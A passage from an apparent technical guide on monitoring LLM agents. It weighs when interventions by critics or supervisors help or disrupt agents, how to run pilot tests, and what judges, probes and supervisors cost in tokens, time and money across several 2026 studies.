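| o3-mini | 0.81 | 66 | 14 | 16% | 15% | 0.47 |

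A high failure rate can't be the whole explanation, because the ALFWorld agents failed just as often and gained almost nothing, and an untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score. The content of the advice probably accounts for much of the difference. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics to identify a mistake and point to a better direction. The ALFWorld warning did neither. Their critics also stayed silent for the first 5 or 10 steps. The effect of content is an inference, because neither study tried both kinds of intervention on the same agents and tasks. ADAPRA's gains are consistent with it, since that supervisor suggested specific fixes. Khan and Khan's mixed results don't help answer the question, because nobody checked whether their agent's answers were right.

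Whether intervention helps also depends on the type of failure. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compares interventions across nine benchmarks and four models and finds that feedback mainly repairs failures that leave a visible signal. Confident errors often leave none, so a monitor may have a low *r* for them even when it has a high *r* for loops.

Intervention doesn't always disrupt an agent's work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as live supervisors of agents in the back office of a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it go ahead or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. After a replacement, the program restored the state just before that action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. Subtracting the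 original action's success rate from the replacement's excludes recoveries that would have happened anyway.

On 62 failing runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 points. On 25 succeeding runs, they raised it by only 0 to 0.8 points, even though one supervisor intervened in 8 of them. Its replacement actions were mostly valid refunds or emails, and the agent still finished the task.

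These figures are more favourable than a builder should expect. Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose outcomes were stable when repeated, so successful runs were hard to disrupt and failed runs were unlikely to recover on their own. The supervisors also supplied the actual next action, which helps more than a hint. Even so, the results show that a false alarm does little damage when the replacement action is sound.

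The same experiment supports the view that a monitor must do more than diagnose failures. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs gained 45.2 points when it saw the complete run and knew the run had failed, but only 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and tell the agent to read something, which did not stop the agent from making the same mistake later.

### Agents that rarely fail

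For a strong agent, the rule is easier to use as a limit on disruption. Intervention helps only if *d* is less than *r*·*p*/(1 − *p*):

| Failure rate alone | Highest tolerable *d* if *r* = 20% | Highest tolerable *d* if *r* = 50% | Largest possible gain if *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 25 points |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 10 points |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 5 points |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.5 points |

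If GLM-4.7-Flash's *r* and *d* from *Steer, Don't Solve* applied to an agent that solves 80% of its tasks, the critic would lower that agent's success rate by about 7 points. A stronger agent may be better at ignoring bad advice, so its *d* could be much lower, but a builder has to measure it.

False alarms matter because, apart from chance, *d* is the share of healthy runs that the monitor interrupts multiplied by the share of those interrupted runs that then fail. If a monitor interrupts 20% of healthy runs and 10% of the interrupted ones fail as a result, *d* is 2%. If *r* is 20%, that is acceptable for an agent that fails one task in ten but too high for one that fails one in twenty. The builder can reduce the first share by raising the alarm threshold, or the second by using a gentler response.

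Stronger agents also correct more of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that use computers and websites in *When to Intervene?*. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors without help, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Waiting two or three steps after a reversible error would therefore avoid many unnecessary interventions, though the study did not test this and some recoveries took dozens of steps.

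In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of intervention more directly by randomly choosing which tool calls a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review. On customer-service tasks, review helped a GPT-5 nano agent both with calls that read data and with calls that changed it. For a Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, the average effect on calls that read data was close to zero, although reviewing account lookups still helped. A strong agent may therefore benefit from a monitor that checks only a few kinds of action. Both agents ran on small models, and the study did not establish whether the effects shrink as agents improve.

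The rule also gives all failures equal weight. Stopping an agent before it deletes a customer's database doesn't raise the success rate if the task fails anyway, but preventing such damage may be the best reason to have a monitor. A builder with a strong agent might log most alarms and intervene only when an action could do serious damage.

### A pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before turning interventions on. The work is worth doing for each kind of task, because *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* finds no setup that is best on every benchmark. A reasonable procedure is:

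1. Pick 50 to 100 tasks that resemble the agent's real work and have a result that a test or a person can check. Fix the monitor's settings before starting.
2. Run every task twice without interventions, while the monitor logs its alarms. The first run is the baseline, and the second shows how many outcomes change by chance.
3. Run every task with interventions on, but none in the first two steps. If the tasks are long, try a version that allows early interventions as well.
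4. Run every task with the same kind of intervention at random moments, as often as the monitor intervened in step 3.
5. Count recoveries and disruptions against the baseline for each of the other runs.

The monitor should outperform both the second unmonitored run and the random interventions. If it only matches the random interventions, its detector adds nothing, and intervening on a fixed schedule would work as well.

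The second unmonitored run is needed because chance changes many outcomes. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other when identical runs were repeated at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points. With 50 tasks, the gap would be about three times as wide.

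A small net change can also hide larger gains and losses. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a web agent was tested on 165 tasks with written guidance added to its prompt. It solved 20 tasks it had failed without the guidance and failed 14 it had solved, a net gain of six. By tracking gains and losses separately, a builder can see which runs to read, and the lost tasks often reveal a fault in the guidance that is easy to fix.

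The estimates from a pilot are rough. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks alone, and intervention recovers 10 of these and disrupts 6 of the 60 successes. The net gain is 4 points. The table gives 95% intervals for this result and for a pilot half the size with the same rates:

| | 100 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 25% | 14% to 40% | 11% to 47% |
| *d* = 10% | 5% to 20% | 3% to 26% |
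| Gain of 4 points | −4 to +12 | −7 to +15 |

The threshold is 0.29, below the failure rate of 0.40, but neither pilot can rule out harm. At the same rates, it would take about 380 tasks for the interval to exclude zero and nearly 800 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. The ALFWorld pilot's *d* of 56% is also imprecise, because it rests on 16 successful runs and would have an interval of about 33% to 77% even if those runs were independent. A pilot with 50 tasks can still detect a loss as large as MiniMax-M2.1's 25.5 points on HotPotQA, which would have an interval of about ±14 points.

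For an agent that fails 5% of its tasks, a sample of 100 contains about five failures, which is too few to estimate *r*. Even if none of the other 95 tasks were disrupted, *d* could be as high as 3%, which is above the limit for either recovery rate in the earlier table. The builder can instead measure *r* on failed tasks collected from the agent's logs, measure *d* on a separate sample of successful ones, and combine both with the agent's real failure rate. Each collected task needs a new run without the monitor as well as one with it, because some of the logged failures happened by chance and would succeed on a second try without a monitor.

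## What monitoring costs per step and per task

A monitor can add delay, use tokens and cost money, and a design that reduces one of these may increase another. SupervisorAgent, for example, saved tokens but made the average task take longer. A language model reads many tokens at once but writes its reply one token at a time, so the time a check takes depends mostly on how much the monitor writes, while the number of tokens it uses depends mostly on how much it reads. The cost depends on both amounts and on the price of the model.

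A monitor can also change the cost per step and the cost per finished task by different amounts. A check that adds 10% to the cost of every step adds 10% to the cost of the run if the number of steps stays the same. But a monitor's hints can shorten or lengthen the run, depending on how good they are, and can change whether it succeeds. The cost per finished task accounts for these effects because it is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2.00 per finished task. If a monitor raises the cost per attempt to $1.20 and the success rate to 60%, a finished task still costs $2.00.

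### The claim that a judge adds 10–15%

Khan and Khan state in their abstract that LLM-as-judge monitoring has "10–15% overhead per step". Their cited source, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), tested whether strong language models can replace people in comparing chatbots' answers. The models' verdicts matched the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

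That judge grades answers after the chatbot has finished, so it has no running agent to slow down, and the study can't support an estimate of overhead per step. Khan and Khan cite no other source for the 10–15% figure, so a builder should treat it as a guess.

Their own measurements are more useful. They put overhead, defined as the monitor's share of total running time, at 10.2% in the first experiment and 11% in the main one. At 11%, the monitor took 11 seconds for every 89 seconds of the agent's work, which added 12.4% to the agent's own time. The 10.2% share added 11.4%.

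These figures are for a monitor that checks every second step. If three checks add 12.4% to a six-step run, each check takes about a quarter as long as a step. Checking every step at the same speed would add about 25%, well above the range that Khan and Khan give for a judge. The checks were also short, since the monitor read only three steps and could write at most 80 tokens. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict would take longer.

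### A cost model for a 50-step run

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 1,500 tokens to the trajectory. A judge that rereads the whole trajectory after every step reads 1,500 tokens at the first check, 3,000 at the second and 75,000 at the last. For *n* steps of *s* tokens each, with a check every *k* steps, the total is

*s* × *n*(*n* + *k*)/(2*k*)

With a check after every step, this comes to 1,912,500 tokens, although the finished trajectory contains only 75,000. A judge that reads only the last *w* steps needs about *s* × *w* × *n*/*k* tokens, or slightly fewer because the first checks have less to read.

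| What the judge reads | When it checks | Tokens read in 50 steps | Tokens read in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | Every step | 1,912,500 | 7,575,000 |
| Last three steps | Every step | 220,500 | 445,500 |
| Last three steps | Every second step | 111,000 | 223,500 |
| Everything so far | Every tenth step | 225,000 | 825,000 |

In a 50-step run, a monitor that reads the whole run so far at every tenth step uses about as many tokens as one that reads three steps at every step. In a 100-step run, the first monitor uses nearly twice as many tokens as the second, because its total grows with the square of the run's length.

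To keep a three-step window from hiding a loop, a builder can add one line for each older step. At 30 tokens a line, this adds about 34,000 tokens, or 15% of the 220,500.

The table leaves out the task and the monitor's instructions, which every check must include. If these come to 1,000 tokens per check, they add 25,000 tokens across the 25 checks in the third row, more than a fifth of the total.

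### Caching and cheaper models

Model providers often charge much less for text they have recently processed. The first request costs a little extra because the provider stores the text in a cache, and later requests that begin with exactly the same text are charged a reduced rate for it. For Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Gandhi and colleagues used prices of $5.50 per million input tokens at the full rate, $6.875 when the provider also stores them, and $0.55 when it reads them from the cache. Output tokens cost $27.50 per million. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they used $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens.

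The next table applies these prices to the 50-step run, assuming an 80-token verdict at each check. Prices change often, so the ratios are likely to stay useful longer than the amounts.

| What the judge reads | When it checks | Opus 4.6, no cache | Opus 4.6, with cache | Qwen3-8B, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | Every step | $10.63 | $1.64 | $0.096 |
| Last three steps | Every step | $1.32 | $1.32 | $0.012 |
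| Last three steps | Every second step | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.006 |
| Everything so far | Every tenth step | $1.25 | $0.61 | $0.011 |

Caching cuts the cost of rereading the whole trajectory at each step by 85%. It doesn't make the three-step window cheaper, because the oldest step drops out at each check and the text no longer begins the same way. With a cache, a judge that reads the whole trajectory therefore costs about a quarter more than one that reads three steps. To get this discount, the builder has to put the instructions and the trajectory first and anything that changes between checks last. Checks also have to be frequent enough that the provider doesn't clear the cache between them.

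Suppose the agent also runs on Opus 4.6 with a cache, and writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens in each step. The agent then costs $2.16. The Opus judge adds 76% to this if it rereads everything at every step, 31% if it reads a three-step window every second step, and 28% if it reads everything every tenth step. A Qwen3-8B judge adds 0.3% with the same three-step window and frequency. A percentage for the cost of "a judge" is therefore of little use unless it comes with the model, how much the judge reads and how often it checks.

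Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics with a 32,768-token context, which holds only 21 steps of this run, so such a critic would have to skip part of a longer trajectory. A small model's low price also doesn't help if its verdicts are poor, as those of their untrained 8-billion-parameter critic often were.

A judge's written output can cost more than the text it reads. If the Opus judge reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, 25 checks cost another $0.69, which doubles the cost of monitoring with a three-step window. The judge generates these tokens one at a time, so they also account for most of the waiting time.

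A judge that uses the same model as the agent could save money by continuing the agent's own conversation, since the provider already has that text in its cache. In this example, checking every step would then cost about $1.16 instead of $1.64. But Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work too leniently in this arrangement, so the saving is probably not worth it.

### How a monitor can earn back its cost

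Late steps cost more than early ones because the agent has a longer history to reread. In the example, the agent's first ten steps cost $0.26 and its last ten cost $0.60. A monitor that costs about $0.61 per run therefore pays for itself if it shortens the average run from 50 steps to 40. A false alarm that sends the agent on a detour and lengthens the run from 50 steps to 55 adds $0.33 to the agent's bill, half the cost of monitoring the whole run with the three-step window every second step.

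Most healthy runs have no wasted steps for a monitor to remove, so the savings have to come from other runs. If one run in five gets stuck in a loop, the monitor has to cut 50 steps from each of those runs to lower the average across all runs by ten steps. This is possible only if looping runs would otherwise continue far beyond 50 steps, as they can under a high step limit.

### What "zero overhead" leaves out

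Khan and Khan report "zero measured inference overhead" for their probe, meaning that it makes no extra model calls and that they measured no added running time. This is plausible because each check takes little computation. Each hidden-state vector in their agent's model has 2,560 numbers, so averaging ten vectors and multiplying the result by the probe's weights takes about 31,000 operations. Generating one token with a model of 4.5 billion parameters takes roughly 9 billion operations, about 300,000 times as many.

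Storing the hidden states can require far more resources than using them. At two bytes per number, the states from all 42 layers for the example run's 75,000 tokens take up about 16 gigabytes, and those from a single layer take up 384 megabytes. If the program averages the ten vectors immediately and keeps only the result, the whole run needs 256 kilobytes. A builder should therefore decide on the layers and the averaging before collecting data, or keep the logged text and recompute the states later, which requires another pass through the model. Exporting the states may also slow the system.

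Labelling usually takes the most work. Khan and Khan want 200 degraded examples, and 3 in 32 steps were degraded in their second round of data collection. At that rate, they would need to label about 2,100 steps, which would take 36 hours at a minute per step. If only 2% of steps were degraded, they would need to label 10,000 steps, which would take 167 hours.

A judge can produce the labels more cheaply. At the Opus prices, grading 10,000 steps with a three-step window costs about $270, as much as monitoring about 400 runs with the same judge every second step. The probe therefore saves money only after about 400 runs. Much of the labeling cost recurs whenever the agent's model changes, so a probe makes most sense for an agent that does thousands of runs on the same model.

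An alarm from the probe also costs money if a language model has to write the hint. In the earlier screening example, where the probe sends 6.7% of steps to a language model, the Opus judge with a three-step window would cost about $0.09 per run instead of $1.32. That is low enough to allow a capable judge where checking every step would be too expensive.

### What the studies measured

The published figures are difficult to compare because each study counts different things:

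| Monitor | Reported cost | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Companion, language model | 10–11% of total time | The monitor's running time, checking every second step | Tokens and money |
| Cognitive Companion, probe | 0% of total time | The probe's running time | Labels, training and storage |
| ADAPRA, easier tasks | $1.0 to $7.5 per attempt | Model charges for the agent and supervisor | Waiting time, other computing, finding the initial criteria |
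| ADAPRA, harder tasks | $1.8 to $8.2 per attempt | The same | The same |
| Opus 4.6 critic for Qwen3-32B | $0.05 to $0.28 per task | Tokens of the agent and critic at list prices | Waiting time |
| 8B critic for Qwen3-Next-80B | $0.08 to $0.03 per task | The same | Waiting time and training the critic |
| SupervisorAgent | 29.68% fewer tokens per task | Tokens of the agents and supervisor | Differences in price between kinds of token |
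| Reasoning Safety Monitor | 0.86 times the usual time | Time per reasoning chain | The monitor's tokens, and any new attempt after a halt |

### Critics that lower or raise the bill

Gandhi and colleagues' results show why cost per task isn't enough. The last column of this table divides their cost per task by the share of tasks solved:

| Agent | Critic | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
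|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | $0.05 | 8.8% | $0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Opus 4.6 | $0.28 | 26.8% | $1.04 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | $0.08 | 20.0% | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Opus 4.6 | $0.17 | 38.2% | $0.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained 8B | $0.03 | 25.2% | $0.12 |

The Opus critic more than doubled the cost per task for Qwen3-Next-80B, but it also nearly doubled the number of solved tasks, so each solved task cost only slightly more. For Qwen3-32B, the cost per task rose more than fivefold and the success rate threefold, so the average cost per solved task went up. The critic added $0.23 per task and helped the agent solve 18 more tasks in every 100, which is about $1.28 for each additional solved task. That is cheap if the alternative is paying a programmer to do the work.

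The trained 8B critic lowered the cost because Qwen3-Next-80B needed fewer steps and the critic's tokens were very cheap. GPT-OSS-20B's cost also fell, from $0.07 to $0.03 per task. These amounts are rounded to the nearest cent, so $0.03 could be anywhere from $0.025 to $0.035. The appendix gives $0.267 for the combination that the main text lists at $0.28. Neither the rounding nor this discrepancy changes the direction of the results.

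The small critic's price holds only if a provider would run the trained version at the same rate as the public Qwen3-8B. A builder who has to rent a graphics processor for it will pay by the hour, even when the critic is idle. Gandhi and colleagues also paid for Opus to write thousands of critiques, then trained the critic on eight graphics processors. This training cost is small per task when spread over many thousands of tasks, but over a few hundred it could easily outweigh the saving of $0.05 per task.

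### A supervisor that costs more than the agent

Naik and colleagues report that ADAPRA's supervisor accounted for 86% of the model charges on the easier tasks and 75% on the harder ones. On the harder tasks, the agent and the supervisor took almost the same number of turns per attempt (123 and 125), but the supervisor's turns cost three times as much. The supervisor's model was much more expensive than the agent's. If the agent's model were equally expensive, the supervisor would cost the same but account for a smaller share of the charges.

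Supervision also increased the agent's turns per attempt on the harder tasks from 96 to 123 and raised the agent's own cost by 18%. Removing the supervisor's ability to run code cut the total cost by only 11% on the easier tasks and 22% on the harder ones, so most of the cost came from reading files and reasoning about them.

Supervision added $1,225 to the total cost of the easier tasks, and about 37 more of the 190 attempts beat the median competitor, at roughly $33 for each extra one. On the harder tasks, it added $1,722, and about 26 more of the 270 attempts beat the median, at $66 each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a better model, which in business could be far more than $66.

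The same money could also pay for more attempts without a supervisor. On the easier tasks, five such attempts cost about $5 per task, and the best of the five beat the median on 71.1% of tasks. A single supervised attempt costs about $7.50 and beat the median on 65.8%. This comparison is biased towards repeated attempts because Naik and colleagues used the leaderboard to identify the best one, and a builder would have to choose without it.

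### Savings in tokens and time

Lin and colleagues report that SupervisorAgent reduced token use on the GAIA benchmark by 29.68%, from 528,000 tokens per task to 371,000. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, which made up 15.45% of the total on average, or about 57,000 per task. The other agents' use therefore fell by around 41%.

Without the function that shortens long tool outputs, the overall saving fell to 15.96%. Nearly half of the original saving therefore came from giving the agents less text to reread, which a builder could do without detecting failures.

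The token saving varies a good deal. Average token use fell by 17% in the results for two attempts per task and by 26% in those for three. On five other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 6% to 24%. The saving also depends on how wasteful the original system was. Lin and colleagues added the supervisor to another framework, AWorld, on 30 tasks chosen for their high token use, and report a saving of 37% compared with a version of AWorld that already had its own checking agent. Compared with AWorld without any checker, the supervised system used 45% more tokens. It solved 11 tasks instead of 7, so it used about 8% fewer tokens per solved task, though a difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

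Tokens also differ in price. At the Opus rates, an output token costs 50 times as much as one read from the cache. Shortening a long web page removes mostly cheap input from the agents' later steps, but the supervisor has to write the shorter version as expensive output. Using 30% fewer tokens could therefore reduce the cost by less than 30%.

The Reasoning Safety Monitor seems to make its model faster. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 0.86 times as long on school mathematics problems with the monitor as without it. Four other detectors slowed the model, with ratios from 1.03 to 2.01. They suggest their monitor saves time by halting faulty reasoning chains early. For example, a ratio of 0.86 would result if the monitor stopped one chain in five after 30% of its usual time and didn't slow the rest.

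A halted chain has no answer, however. If the builder wants one, the model has to try again, and the ratio doesn't appear to include that time. The time taken by chains that the monitor allows to finish is a fairer measure of delay, but the study doesn't report it separately. During attacks the monitor does save time, because without it the chain would run until it reached its limit. In one attack that traps the model in a loop, the monitor reduced the time from 428 seconds to less than 4.

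The token figures in the same study count only what the monitored model generates. The monitor can read many more tokens than that, because at every check it rereads its instructions, which are roughly 700 tokens long, and all the steps so far. For a chain of 20 steps with 50 tokens each, the monitor reads about 24,500 tokens to check 1,000. A cache and a cheap model would make this affordable, but the published counts would still leave out most of the tokens that the system uses.
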